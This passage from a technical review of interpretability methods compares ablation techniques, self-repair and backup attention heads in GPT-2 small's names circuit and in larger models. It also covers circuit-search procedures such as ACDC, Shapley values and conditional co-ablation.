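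| Head | Group | Pure effect (denoising) | Noising effect | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 | 0.294 | −2.281 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −0.473 | −1.558 |
| L10H0 | Name mover | 0.821 | 0.378 | −0.443 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.214 | 1.236 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.082 | 1.062 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | −1.249 | 0.365 |

L9H9 has the largest pure effect of any head, but noising it lowers the margin by only 0.294, which ranks it twelfth out of 144. Noising L9H6, another name mover, raises the margin, so it ranks 142nd. Noising heads one at a time and keeping only those that lower the margin would therefore discard L9H6, one of the three heads that supply the answer.

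Denoising, in turn, misses heads that noising finds. L8H6 is the most important head by noising but ranks 133rd by denoising. This head steers attention towards "Mary" and away from "John", but a corrupted prompt with three random names will usually contain neither, so there is nothing useful to steer towards. Denoising misses the induction heads and the other heads that detect the repeated name for the same reason.

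These rankings also depend on the choice of corrupted prompt. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues instead swapped the two names, noising and denoising gave nearly the same ranking, with a correlation of 0.919. None of the four induction heads then ranked in the top 26 under noising, although L5H5 had ranked second with the three-name prompts. The effects also varied between prompts. For 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, the standard deviation of the pure effect across prompts was larger than its average.

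Aghilar and colleagues mean-ablated ten of the circuit's heads in all 1,024 possible combinations and report single effects of −0.052 for L9H9, 0.153 for L9H6 and −0.235 for L10H0. All three have the opposite sign from the noising effects in the table, so the sign of a name mover's single effect seems to depend on the prompts and on what replaces the signal. In both studies, ablating L9H9 alone does far less damage than its pure effect would suggest.

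The same experiment suggests redundancy earlier in the circuit, between the duplicate token head L3H0 and the induction head L5H5. With some combinations of the other eight heads, the two together added less than the sum of what each added separately, by up to 0.226, and with no combination did they add more. This fits the finding that duplicate token heads and induction heads both signal the same repeated name. Induction and S-inhibition heads, by contrast, mostly depended on each other, as expected of successive steps. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found the same dependence in all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and one of the nine heads that detect the repeat.

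### Ablating every head does less damage than ablating the circuit

Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating the 26 heads in the circuit lowered the margin by 4.75, while ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Ablating the circuit alone also lowered the margin more in 860 of the 1,000 individual prompt pairs. If the 26 heads did the task and the other 118 had no effect on it, the two ablations would lower the margin by about the same amount.

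The interaction formula explains the difference. Ablating only the 118 heads outside the circuit lowered the margin by 1.44, and the interaction between the two sets was −2.52.

D(all heads) = 4.75 + 1.44 − 2.52 = 3.67

This matches the measured 3.68 up to rounding. Once the circuit is ablated, the effect of the outside heads is 1.44 − 2.52 = −1.08, so ablating them as well raises the margin by 1.08. The outside heads therefore push the model towards the wrong name when the circuit is ablated, although they help it find the right name when the circuit is working.

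If the intact margin was close to the 3.56 that Wang and colleagues measured, ablating the circuit lowered it to about −1.2, a clear preference for "John", and ablating every head lowered it to about −0.1, almost no preference. The second result is expected when no head carries any information about the names. The first is harder to interpret because the remaining heads were processing a mixture of signals from two different prompts. The damage of 4.75 therefore includes a push towards the wrong answer as well as the loss of the circuit's contribution, so damage does not have to grow as researchers ablate more heads.

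### What counts as a backup

A backup should matter more when the component it backs up is removed. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested this by noising each of the eight heads twice, once in the intact model and once with all three name movers ablated. The difference between the two effects is the interaction between that head and the name movers as a group.

| Head | Behaviour described in 2022 | Effect, intact | Effect, name movers ablated | Change |
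|---|---|---|---|---|
| L10H10 | Like a name mover | 0.113 | 0.098 | −0.015 |
| L10H1 | Like a name mover | 0.110 | 0.127 | 0.017 |
| L9H0 | Like a name mover | −0.024 | −0.015 | 0.009 |
| L10H6 | Like a name mover | 0.177 | 0.274 | 0.097 |
| L10H2 | Copies both names | 0.052 | 0.312 | 0.260 |
| L11H9 | Copies both names | 0.045 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| L9H7 | Writes against "John" | 0.336 | 0.364 | 0.028 |
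| L11H2 | Mostly copies "John" | −0.359 | 0.237 | 0.596 |

Three of the four heads that behave like name movers have about the same effect before and after the knockout. L10H2, which copies both names, fits the "backup" label much better because its effect rises from 0.05 to 0.31. L11H2 changes the most, but it reverses its effect rather than going from inactive to active. It lowers the margin in the intact model and raises it after the knockout.

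How Wang and colleagues chose the eight heads helps explain the mismatch. They applied their 2 percent threshold to a head's direct effect after the knockout, so a head could pass even if the knockout hadn't changed its effect. They also excluded heads that already belonged to another group, including L10H7. Its noising effect went from −1.25 to 0.27 when Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the name movers, a bigger change than in any of the eight.

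The three heads that are unchanged in the 2026 figures may still compensate for other heads. Noising measures a head's total effect, which includes how later heads respond. L10H10's direct contribution could therefore grow after the knockout while its total effect stays the same, if other heads compensate when L10H10 is ablated too. The two measures do differ for L10H6. Gong and colleagues found that its direct contribution tripled, from 0.07 to 0.21, whereas its total effect in the table rises by about half.

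The list of eight may also be too short. Gong and colleagues searched for backup heads without removing any heads, by looking for ones that attend to "Mary" and can copy names but contribute little in the intact model. Three of the five heads they found were on the 2022 list, and the other two were L11H1 and L11H6. When the researchers removed the name movers and stopped these five from responding, the margin fell by a further 0.514, compared with 0.134 when they stopped comparable heads instead.

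"Backup" is therefore a poor description of a head unless we say which heads it backs up. L10H2 is a backup for the three name movers in the sense that its total effect grows when they are ablated. For L10H10, the evidence so far supports only the weaker claim that it helps the model predict "Mary", whether or not the name movers are ablated.

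## What an ablation does to the rest of the network

The damage D(S) can overstate or understate what the components in S contributed. An unsuitable replacement value usually increases it, and compensation by other components usually reduces it.

### What each replacement removes and adds

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways a replacement value can lower performance. Deletion removes information the component carried about the current prompt, and spoofing puts false information in its place. For example, a signal taken from a prompt about the Louvre may lead the model to treat a prompt about the Colosseum as one about the Louvre. A replacement can also conflict with the rest of the network. If the duplicate token heads in the names task now signal that "Mary" is repeated while the induction heads still signal "John", later layers receive a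 combination that may never have occurred in training.

Suppose a component outputs 6 on half the prompts and 2 on the other half, and the network's answer is that number. The last column of the table gives the average squared error after each kind of ablation.

| Replacement | Value used | What it removes | What it can add | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Everything the component carries, including what is the same on every prompt | A value the component never produces | 20 |
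| Interchange | The value on a matched prompt (2 for 6, 6 for 2) | Only what differs between the two prompts | The matched prompt's answer | 16 |
| Resample | The value on a random prompt (6 or 2) | What is specific to this prompt | Details of another prompt | 8 |
| Mean | The average, 4 | What varies between prompts | A blend that may fit no prompt | 4 |
| Optimal | The constant with the lowest error, here also 4 | What varies between prompts | As little as any constant can | 4 |

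The zero, mean, resample and optimal values do not depend on the current prompt, so all four delete everything the component carried about it. Any difference in error between them must come from spoofing. In this example, zero ablation gives an error of 20, only 4 of which comes from lost information. In interchange ablation, the replacement does depend on the prompt. Here it inverts the signal without deleting it, since a 2 always means the right answer was 6.

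Li and Janson propose optimal ablation, which replaces a component's output with the constant a\* that minimizes g(a), the average loss when the component always outputs a. The loss measures how far the predictions move from those of the intact model. No other prompt-independent replacement gives a lower expected loss, because the expected loss of a randomly drawn replacement is an average of g over the values drawn, and an average cannot be lower than the minimum. There is usually no formula for a\*, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

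They compared these methods on every attention head and MLP in GPT-2 small, using the names task. For the median component, the loss from optimal ablation was 11 percent of the loss from zero ablation, 18 percent of the loss from resampling and 33 percent of the loss from mean ablation. They attribute the rest to spoofing, which would account for most of the damage measured by the three older methods. The loss from optimal ablation was much closer to the loss from interchange ablation with unrelated names, at 89 percent. These two methods also ranked the components similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.907, compared with 0.590 between zero and interchange ablation.

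Optimal ablation can miss a component whose signal never changes, because a constant can replace that signal perfectly. The heads in the toy AND and OR gates always output 1, so replacing them with their mean or with the best constant would do no damage. A component that signals to later layers that a name should follow could look unimportant for the same reason. Optimal ablation also makes interactions harder to interpret. If researchers fit new constants for every set they ablate, D(A,B) uses different replacements from D(A) and D(B), and I(A,B) partly reflects that difference.

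### Circuits that pass with one replacement and fail with another

The choice of replacement also affects faithfulness tests of whole circuits. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024), Miller, Chughtai and Saunders retested three published circuits, one of which identifies which of three sports an athlete plays. That circuit worked when mean values replaced the edges outside it, but its accuracy fell to zero with values from other prompts, because a value from another athlete's prompt pushes the model towards that athlete's sport, while a mean favours no particular sport. They concluded that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. In the names task, for example, a circuit tested with zero ablation has to compute that the answer is a name, information that a mean over similar prompts would already supply.

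*Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) reports equally large differences in newer models. Senthil Kumar fine-tunes models so that fewer edges carry a behaviour, and replaces all other edges by interchange ablation. In one task, the model completes the documentation of a Python function. The circuit selected for this task had 3 edges and an accuracy of 0.97 in Gemma-3-1B, and 697 edges and an accuracy of 1.00 in Llama-3.2-3B. With mean ablation, a 64-edge circuit in Gemma-3-1B and a 512-edge circuit in Llama-3.2-3B both scored 0.00, but a 512-edge circuit in the smaller Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92.

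Llama-3.2-3B has 20,329 edges, so a 512-edge circuit leaves out more than 97 percent of them, and most of what each component receives is replacement signal. Interchange ablation takes that signal from a real prompt in the same format. A high score therefore shows that the circuit is sufficient while the rest of the network processes a similar prompt. It doesn't show that the circuit can do the task alone, and Senthil Kumar doesn't claim it can.

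Some results hold under every replacement tested. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies a model that sees sums whose answers are all one too high and has to continue the pattern. Ablating the heads responsible returned the model to ordinary addition on every test item, whether the replacement was zero, a mean or a value specific to each prompt. Gong and colleagues ranked the heads of GPT-2 small in two ways and scored each ranking by the chance that a known backup ranks above a head that isn't one, where 0.5 is guessing. Ranking heads by the damage from ablating each one alone scored between 0.60 and 0.75, depending on the replacement. Ranking them by how their effect changes once the name movers are ablated scored between 0.94 and 0.97 across all four replacements.

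Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, defend mean ablation. They train small models in which most weights are zero, search for circuits, and hold everything outside a circuit at its mean over the training text. They answer three objections:

- Mean values can put the network into states it never normally reaches. Gao and colleagues reply that this matters only if the circuit depends on the parts they ablated, and that strange states should hurt performance much more often than they help.
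- The effect on the score is unpredictable. They accept that this adds noise, but think it unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is.
- A mean removes variation that the model may need. To guard against this, they also ablate the circuit itself and confirm that performance collapses.

They add that mean ablation finds more complete circuits than swapping signals between paired prompts. In one of their tasks, the model has to recall whether a variable holds a set or a string. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so a swap never disturbs the part of the circuit that copies the name.

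This defence works for tests of sufficiency. When researchers ablate everything outside a circuit, spoofing usually lowers the circuit's score, so a high score is still good evidence. When they ablate the circuit itself, spoofing adds to the damage and makes the circuit look more important than it is. That weakens the reply to the third objection, which relies on such a test. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits are not fully faithful. In early experiments, circuits did much worse when the researchers replaced the ablated parts with random values from the training text instead of means.

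### The Hydra effect and early explanations of self-repair

Even a replacement that adds no false information changes what later components receive, and their response may offset the loss. The backup heads in GPT-2 small were an early example of this self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) then described it at the level of whole layers. As *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (Khemais, 2026) summarizes it, later layers compensate when researchers ablate an attention layer, so the measured importance of that layer reflects the compensation as well as its own role. *The Hydra Effect*, which studied the language model Chinchilla 7B, also found that the model's late MLPs push down the score of the leading answer.

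*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) examines two mechanisms of self-repair. One is normalization, which rescales the residual stream before the answer is read out. If ablating a head makes the stream 5 percent smaller, normalization multiplies the remaining contributions by about 1.05. Contributions that total 3.0 then count for about 3.16, and the extra 0.16 offsets part of the loss from the ablation even though no other component has changed its output.

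The other mechanism is anti-erasure. Suppose an early component adds x to an answer's score, and a later component that reads this signal subtracts 0.7x, for a net gain of 0.3x. Zeroing the early component makes the later one stop subtracting, so the score falls by only 0.3x instead of x. The 0.7x difference looks like repair. Rushing and Nanda found that small sets of MLP neurons behave this way. McDougall and colleagues had described the same pattern in attention heads such as the negative name mover L10H7.

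In anti-erasure, a later component that was already subtracting from the answer before the ablation stops doing so. A spare route would start to supply the answer only after the ablation. If most compensation comes from anti-erasure, a small D(A) does not mean that the network has a second way to do the task.

### Ablations as doses

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that components have such a standing opposition, and that ablation merely releases it. Their method measures every replacement value on a single scale. Take two matched prompts with opposite answers. Let a be a component's activation on the current prompt and a′ its activation on the partner prompt. Then

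m = (a + a′)/2

Δ = a′ − a

and replacing the activation with v gives a dose of

λ(v) = 2(m − v)/Δ

The dose is +1 when the activation is unchanged, −1 when the partner's value replaces it, and 0 at the midpoint between them, where the activation no longer distinguishes the two answers.

Take the component from the earlier table, which outputs 6 on one prompt and 2 on its partner. On the prompt with 6, m = 4 and Δ = −4, so setting the activation to zero gives

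λ(0) = 2(4 − 0)/(−4) = −2

That is beyond a full swap. On the prompt with 2, Δ is +4, and the same zeroing gives a dose of +2, which doubles the original signal.

| Replacement | Dose on the prompt with 6 | Dose on the prompt with 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | +1 | +1 |
| Mean (4) | 0 | 0 |
| Partner's value | −1 | −1 |
| Zero | −2 | +2 |

If everything after this component were linear, zero and mean ablation would do the same damage on average across the two prompts. Zeroing removes three units of signal on one prompt and adds one on the other, for an average loss of one unit, the same as mean ablation. The effects on the individual prompts would still be very different.

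Mean ablation can also overshoot. If two matched prompts give activations of 6 and 5 while the overall mean is 4, the dose on the prompt with 6 is 2(5.5 − 4)/(−1) = −3. In Ahmad and colleagues' data, some mean ablations reached a dose of magnitude 5.1. With resampling from a balanced set of prompts, the dose in each run is randomly either near +1, which changes almost nothing, or near −1, which nearly inverts the signal.

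The scale also helps explain why swapping and zeroing can disagree about which components matter. Khemais shows that when a component feeds directly into a linear readout, swapping measures the difference between its values on two prompts, while zeroing measures its value on one. If the activation is 6 on both prompts, swapping has no effect but zeroing has an effect of 6. If the activations are 1 and −1, swapping has an effect of 2 and zeroing has an effect of 1.

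### Counterweights and relays

Ahmad and colleagues tested their argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to judge whether simple factual statements were true. Each true statement had a false partner that differed in one detail. In each model they found a core of one or two MLP neurons. Setting these neurons to the values they take on the partner statement lowered the model's preference for the right verdict by 53 to 57 percent.

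They then measured, in three steps, how later units respond to the core. Each unit is a single neuron or a single direction in what a head or MLP writes to the residual stream, so it is smaller than a head or layer.

1. Run the model on a statement with the core held at dose λ.
2. Run it on the partner statement with the core at the same dose, and record the later unit's activation.
3. Repeat the first run with that recorded activation in the unit, and measure how far the margin for the right verdict falls.

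The fall is the unit's contribution E(λ) at that dose. It is positive if the unit supports the right verdict and negative if the unit works against it. Ahmad and colleagues found that for most units it follows a straight line between −1 and +1:

E(λ) = own + γλ

The term "own" is what the unit contributes from sources other than the core, and γ is how strongly it responds to the core. A unit with a negative γ is called a counterweight, and one with a positive γ is called a relay.

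One counterweight is a neuron in layer 27 of the Qwen model. On true statements its "own" term is −1.78 and its γ is −1.16. Its fitted contribution is −2.94 in the intact model, −1.78 with the core at dose 0, and −0.62 after a full swap. Removing the core's signal raises the contribution by 1.16. The neuron still pushes against the right verdict, but less strongly, so in a before-and-after comparison it would seem to be helping the model recover.

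Of the 81 later units tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. In GPT-2 small's names circuit, seven of the ten later heads tested followed the same law, and all seven were counterweights. The weights alone also partly predicted how strongly each unit would respond. Units whose input weights better matched what the core writes tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. This supports the claim that the connection exists before any ablation, although the weights did not predict whether a unit was a counterweight or a relay.

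### How far the evidence goes

Ahmad and colleagues chose units whose output weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "wrong". They fixed the list before running the experiments, so they did not select units to fit the results. But units with readable labels may not be typical, and a spare route could run through untested units. The ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays applies only to this list.

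They fitted each line at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then tested it at +½ and −½. The lines predicted the contributions at the new doses to within about 9 percent of each unit's range and explained 65 to 91 percent of the variance, depending on the model. But the new doses lie between the old ones, so almost any smooth curve would do well. A quadratic curve through the same three doses had less than a sixth of the line's chi-squared error. The test therefore shows that the response is smooth and roughly linear, but not that a straight line describes it best.

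Beyond a full swap, most units' responses level off and the law no longer holds. Many ordinary ablations are in this range, including the dose of −2 in the example above.

Normalization does not explain the results. It multiplies every contribution by the same positive number, so it cannot make a unit that pushed against the right verdict push toward it, yet several units changed sign in this way at larger doses. For three example units, Ahmad and colleagues calculated that normalization could account for at most 4.5 percent of the change. This limit applies only to their dosed swaps. Deleting a signal usually shrinks the residual stream, whereas swapping it for another may not, and they say the limit does not carry over to deletion.

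The biggest gap in the argument is that a negative slope does not show that a unit opposes the right verdict. Compare three invented units:

| Unit | E at dose +1 | E at dose +½ | E at dose 0 | Rise from +1 to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure counterweight | −0.5 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Gradual spare route | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Spare route with a threshold | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Comparing the intact model with a single ablation at dose 0 shows the same rise of 0.5 in all three cases. A half dose reveals the threshold, but it can't distinguish the pure counterweight from the gradual spare route, because both follow straight lines with a slope of −0.5. Ahmad and colleagues would call both counterweights, even though one opposes the verdict in the intact model and the other does nothing there. Their list includes a neuron with an "own" term of +0.251 and a slope of −0.048. By the fitted line,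 this neuron contributes +0.203 in the intact model, so it already supports the right verdict there.

Researchers can separate counterweights from spare routes by holding the core at dose 0 and then ablating the later unit. In the table, ablating the pure counterweight at that dose has no effect, while ablating either spare route causes a drop of 0.5. The test depends on getting the dose right. If zeroing the core produced a dose of −2 and the line continued that far, the pure counterweight would contribute +1.0, and ablating it would do as much damage as if it were a spare route. A few more measurements at doses between +1 and 0 would show whether a spare route responds gradually or switches on at a threshold. Ahmad and colleagues say they cannot rule out units that become active only under ablation.

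### Released opposition and backup in larger models

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, divide self-repair into separate amounts. They zero the heads that copy the right name in the names task and add up what those heads had been contributing directly to the margin. The damage is smaller than this removed contribution whenever the rest of the network compensates:

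damage = removed contribution − release − backup response − normalization

Release is the change in a few heads that normally make the right name less likely. The backup response is the net change in all the other heads and MLPs. In GPT-2 XL, removing ten name-copying heads led to 0.97 of repair, of which release supplied 0.32, the backup response 0.51, and normalization 0.14. With twenty or more heads removed, the backup response was at least twice the release.

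These results complicate but don't refute the claim that self-repair happens only because components that opposed the ablated one stop opposing it. The backup response includes every component outside the small group of suppressing heads, and some of those components could also be weaker suppressors. Gupta and colleagues did not measure how each component responds to a series of doses.

They tested whether the responses matter in six Pythia models. After removing a similar contribution from each model, they held selected heads at their normal output so that the heads could not respond to the removal.

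| Model size (parameters) | Removed contribution | Damage | Damage with backup heads held | Damage with backup and suppressing heads held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.797 | −0.067 | 0.078 | 0.728 |
| 1 billion | 0.795 | −0.226 | −0.125 | 0.815 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.756 | −0.027 | 0.354 | 0.464 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.888 | 0.476 | 1.316 | 1.770 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.829 | 0.561 | 0.675 | 0.905 |
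| 12 billion | 0.851 | 0.581 | 0.878 | 1.018 |

In every model, ablation did more damage when the backup heads could not respond. In the smallest model, most of the repair came from the suppressing heads, which had been taking away about a quarter of the intact margin. In the largest, they had been taking away only about 5 percent, so a drop in their suppression could restore less of the margin.

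The three smallest models lost a contribution of nearly 0.8 and showed no damage, while the three largest lost slightly more and showed damage of about 0.5 to 0.6. Researchers who saw just the damage figures would conclude that the name-copying heads matter only in the larger models.

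## Searching for sets of components by cumulative and conditional ablation

When other components compensate for a lost one, researchers have to ablate components in sets to find the circuit. The difficulty is choosing which sets to try. The 38 candidates that Shih and colleagues scanned form 73,815 sets of four, not counting sets of other sizes. Each set needs its own run, meaning one pass of the test prompts through the ablated model. In practice, researchers test a small share of the possible sets, and what they miss depends on how they choose them.

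A two-way OR gate among 38 candidate components is enough to show most of the failures. Components A and B can each produce the output alone, and the other 36 do nothing. The score stays at 1 until both are ablated.

| Procedure | Runs for 38 candidates | Result on the two-way OR |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked cumulative ablation | 75 | Shows no damage until the set happens to include both branches |
| Greedy forward addition | Up to 741 | Has no first step to take |
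| Backward pruning | 38 | Keeps one branch and drops the other |
| Combined noising and denoising | 76 | Keeps both branches |
| Every subset | About 275 billion | Finds both branches |

### Growing the ablated set

Ranked cumulative ablation makes one ranking and follows it to the end:

1. Ablate each candidate alone and rank the candidates by damage.
2. Ablate the top candidate, then the top two, then the top three, and so on.
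3. Record the damage after each addition, and keep the set at which it reaches a chosen level.

The ranking takes 38 runs and also gives the first point of the curve, so the curve needs only 37 more. Estimating the ranking from gradients takes less compute.

On the OR gate, ablating any single candidate does no damage, so the ranking is arbitrary. In a random order, cumulative ablation reaches the second branch at the 26th candidate on average, when the ablated set also contains 24 irrelevant components. The researcher can still identify these by restoring the set's members one at a time, because restoring A or B brings the whole behaviour back and restoring any other component changes nothing. But a researcher who stopped after 20 candidates would catch both branches only 27 percent of the time.

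Greedy forward addition makes a new ranking after every step:

1. Ablate each candidate alone, and leave the most damaging one ablated.
2. Ablate each remaining candidate in turn, and add the one that raises the damage most.
3. Repeat until no candidate raises the damage by more than a threshold.

Ten steps take 335 runs. The extra runs are useful when a backup is only partial. Suppose ablating A does damage of 0.3 because B restores the other 0.7. The search picks A first, and in the next round the damage from ablating B rises from 0 to 0.7. With a perfect OR gate, the search has no such starting point, because no candidate does any damage alone. If the researcher happened to ablate A first, the next round would find B.

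A search can instead start with everything ablated and grow a set of restored components. Restoring either branch then brings the output back, so the first-round scores reveal both. But once the search has restored A, restoring B adds nothing, so a greedy search that never returns to its first-round scores ends with only one branch.

### Pruning backwards

Automated Circuit Discovery (ACDC), which Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts with the whole network and cuts the edges it can do without. Chen and colleagues set out its steps:

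1. Sort the components so that those nearest the output come first.
2. Take an edge into the current component, and replace its signal with the one from the corrupted prompt.
3. Measure how much further this moves the output probabilities from those of the intact network.
4. If the increase is below a threshold τ, leave the edge cut for good. Otherwise, restore it.
5. Continue until every edge has had its turn.

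Testing each edge takes one run, so the graph of GPT-2 small described earlier would take 11,611 runs. On the OR gate, the search discards the branch it tests first and keeps the other. The resulting circuit is faithful but contains no sign of the discarded branch.

Backward pruning can also lose a circuit that has no spare routes. Step 4 compares each cut with the already pruned network, so small losses build up. If each of twenty cuts adds a loss slightly below τ, the search can remove all twenty edges, for a total loss of nearly 20τ. A lower threshold would keep them, along with more edges that don't matter.

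### Testing each edge in both directions

Chen and colleagues keep both branches of the OR gate by testing each edge twice, once by noising it in the clean run and once by denoising it in the corrupted run. They keep the edge if the two effects add up to more than τ. For branch A, the noising effect is 0 and the denoising effect is 1, so A stays. The search then returns A to its corrupted value in the denoising run, so B is tested under the same conditions and also stays.

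The combined search doubles the number of runs and produces more complete circuits. On three tasks in GPT-2 small, removing a circuit found by the combined search hurt performance more than removing an equally large circuit found by noising alone. The gap was widest for the gradient-based method, as expected, because that method finds no OR branches with noising alone.

The senders in each OR gate almost always had the same function, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head. Researchers who already know roughly what each head does could therefore narrow the search by ablating heads with the same function together before trying other sets.

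The combined test fails when a gate needs any two of three senders. Noising one sender has no effect because the other two are enough, and denoising one has no effect because one is too few. A gradient-based search misses all three senders, and a pruning search discards the first one it tests and keeps the other two. Noising and denoising also both miss dormant backups.

### Testing every subset

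Ablating every combination of components on a list detects every gate whose senders are all on that list. Three components take 7 runs, ten take 1,023 and twenty take more than a million. Researchers therefore have to shorten the list first, usually with a faster method that can miss some of the senders.

*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026) ablated all seven combinations of features in each of eight sets of three in Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells. Each feature is a direction in the model's activations found by a second network called a sparse autoencoder. Ablating three features from the same biological pathway together had about 59 percent of the sum of their separate effects. For pairs, the figure was 74 percent.

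The "redundancy" in the title refers to this shortfall. If the features were spare routes for one another, their joint effect would instead exceed the sum. Only 7 of 5,000 measured effects did, so the experiment found almost no spare routes. The features seem to disrupt mostly the same things downstream, so ablating a third feature adds little. Eight triplets are also a very small sample, since the 4,065 features that Kendiukhov traced in one layer can form about 11 billion triplets.

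### Credit depends on the order

When components interact, the size of each step in a cumulative curve depends on the order of ablation, so a step can't be read as the contribution of the component added there. In the partial backup above, ablating both A and B does damage of 1. Ablating A first does 0.3 of this damage, and then ablating B does the other 0.7. In the reverse order, ablating B does no damage and ablating A then does all of it.

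The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, removes this dependence by averaging over all orders:

φ(A) = average of D(P and A) − D(P)

P is the set of components ablated before A in a given order. With two components there are two orders, so the average for A is (0.3 + 1)/2 = 0.65 and the average for B is (0.7 + 0)/2 = 0.35.

Shapley values add up to the damage from ablating all the candidates together. Each branch of an OR gate gets a share, and a component that never changes the damage gets zero, so the values distinguish spare routes from irrelevant components. Computing them exactly requires ablating every subset, but researchers can estimate them by ablating components in random orders and averaging the damage each one adds, as in Neuron Shapley (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020). With 38 candidates, a hundred orders take about 3,800 runs and estimate each OR branch's value of 0.5 with a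 standard error of 0.05.

*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) compared Shapley and single-component estimates on simulated gene networks with known interactions. The Shapley estimates had a correlation of 0.789 with the true ranking, compared with 0.412 for the single-component estimates. The simulation builds in the assumptions of the theory under test, as Kendiukhov points out, so the results are weak evidence about trained models.

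Averaging also hides the kind of gate. Three quite different circuits give the same Shapley values:

| Gate | Increments if A goes first | Increments if B goes first | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | A 0, B 1 | B 0, A 1 | 0.5 each |
| AND | A 1, B 0 | B 1, A 0 | 0.5 each |
| Additive, half each | A 0.5, B 0.5 | B 0.5, A 0.5 | 0.5 each |

Researchers can avoid this loss without extra computation by keeping the separate increments. These help distinguish OR gates from AND gates, because ablating a branch of an OR gate does damage late in the order, while ablating a branch of an AND gate does damage early.

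### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues ask a narrower question, which is what starts to matter once a particular set of components has gone. The researcher supplies this starting set S, for example the three name movers in GPT-2 small. Their method, conditional co-ablation, then scores every other component u:

1. Run the intact model and record its raw scores for all possible next tokens.
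2. Ablate u alone and measure how far the scores move. Call the size of this change E(u).
3. Ablate S and record the new scores.
4. Ablate u as well and measure how far the scores move from those in step 3. Call this E(u given S).
5. Subtract: score(u) = E(u given S) − E(u).

A component scores zero if it is equally important whether or not S is ablated, and it gets a positive score if it becomes important when S is ablated.

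If vᵢ is the change in the raw score of token i, and pᵢ is the probability that the intact model gives that token, the size of a change is

E = Σ pᵢ (vᵢ − v̄)², with v̄ = Σ pᵢ vᵢ

averaged over the prompts. Subtracting v̄ removes any shift shared by all tokens, which would leave the predictions unchanged. The formula covers the whole vocabulary, so the researcher does not have to specify the right answer.

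The method takes 2n + 2 runs for n candidates. Scoring the heads of GPT-2 small on 48 prompts took about six seconds, and scoring the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B took six minutes.

The earlier point that the intact model can hide a dormant backup has a short proof. Take a network whose output is

z = z₀ + [q + (1 − q)·b]·w

Here z₀ is everything else the network contributes, and w is a push towards the answer. The value of q is 1 when the primary set is present and 0 when it is gone, and b is the activation of a backup. The activation of an irrelevant component, c, does not appear in the formula. Let b and c both equal 1.

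When q = 1, the bracket is 1 whatever b is. Setting b or c to zero changes nothing, and the gradient for each is zero, so neither test distinguishes b from c. When q = 0, the bracket equals b, so setting b to zero removes the push, while setting c to zero still changes nothing.

The proof applies only to scores computed for one component at a time. A score that instead compares components, based on which heads are active together, nearly matched conditional co-ablation at recovering the known backups.

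A second result explains what removing S reveals. If S contains two components, s and t, then the change in u's effect after both have gone is

I(u,s) + I(u,t) + I(u,s,t)

For an OR gate with three branches, both pairwise terms are 0 and the three-way term is 1. Removing s and t therefore reveals the effect of u, which a search through pairs would have missed. The terms can also cancel. In the gate that needs any two of three senders, they are 1, 1 and −2, so the change in u's effect is 0. Removing s and t has already destroyed the output, so removing u as well has no further effect. A starting set can therefore be too large to reveal a component's effect, as well as too small.

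### Recovering the known backups

Gong and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 small. They started from the three name movers and ranked the other 141 heads. Each ranking's ROC-AUC is the chance that it places a known backup above a head that isn't one.

| Ranking | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of ablating each head alone | 0.603 |
| Best score from the intact model alone | 0.665 |
| Effect after removing the name movers, without the subtraction | 0.758 |
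| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |
| Change in direct effect on the right name | 0.971 |

Part of the 0.941 in the last row reflects agreement with an earlier definition, because the method closely follows how Wang and colleagues picked the eight backups in 2022, by their direct effects after ablating the name movers. Any method that uses the model in that condition has an advantage on this test. The difference between 0.758 and 0.941 is more informative, because both rankings use the ablated model and differ only in the subtraction.

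The method also depends on the choice of starting set. The researchers drew 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, in the damage they did, and in how far they moved the output. Starting from these sets, the method recovered the backups with a ROC-AUC of 0.40, slightly worse than guessing. The backups therefore respond to the loss of the name movers in particular, rather than to general disruption of the same size.

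To check that the eight top-ranked heads do some of the repair, they removed the name movers and held those eight heads at their normal outputs. The margin fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the eight known backups and 0.27 for eight random heads. The figure for random heads varied widely between prompt sets.

They also added the eight heads to a circuit that lacked backups, then compared how the circuit and the full model responded to losing the name movers. The gap between the two responses shrank from 0.47 to 0.24. Adding heads chosen without the subtraction shrank the gap further, to 0.18, but those heads matched the known backups less well, so a small gap is weak evidence that a search has found the right heads.

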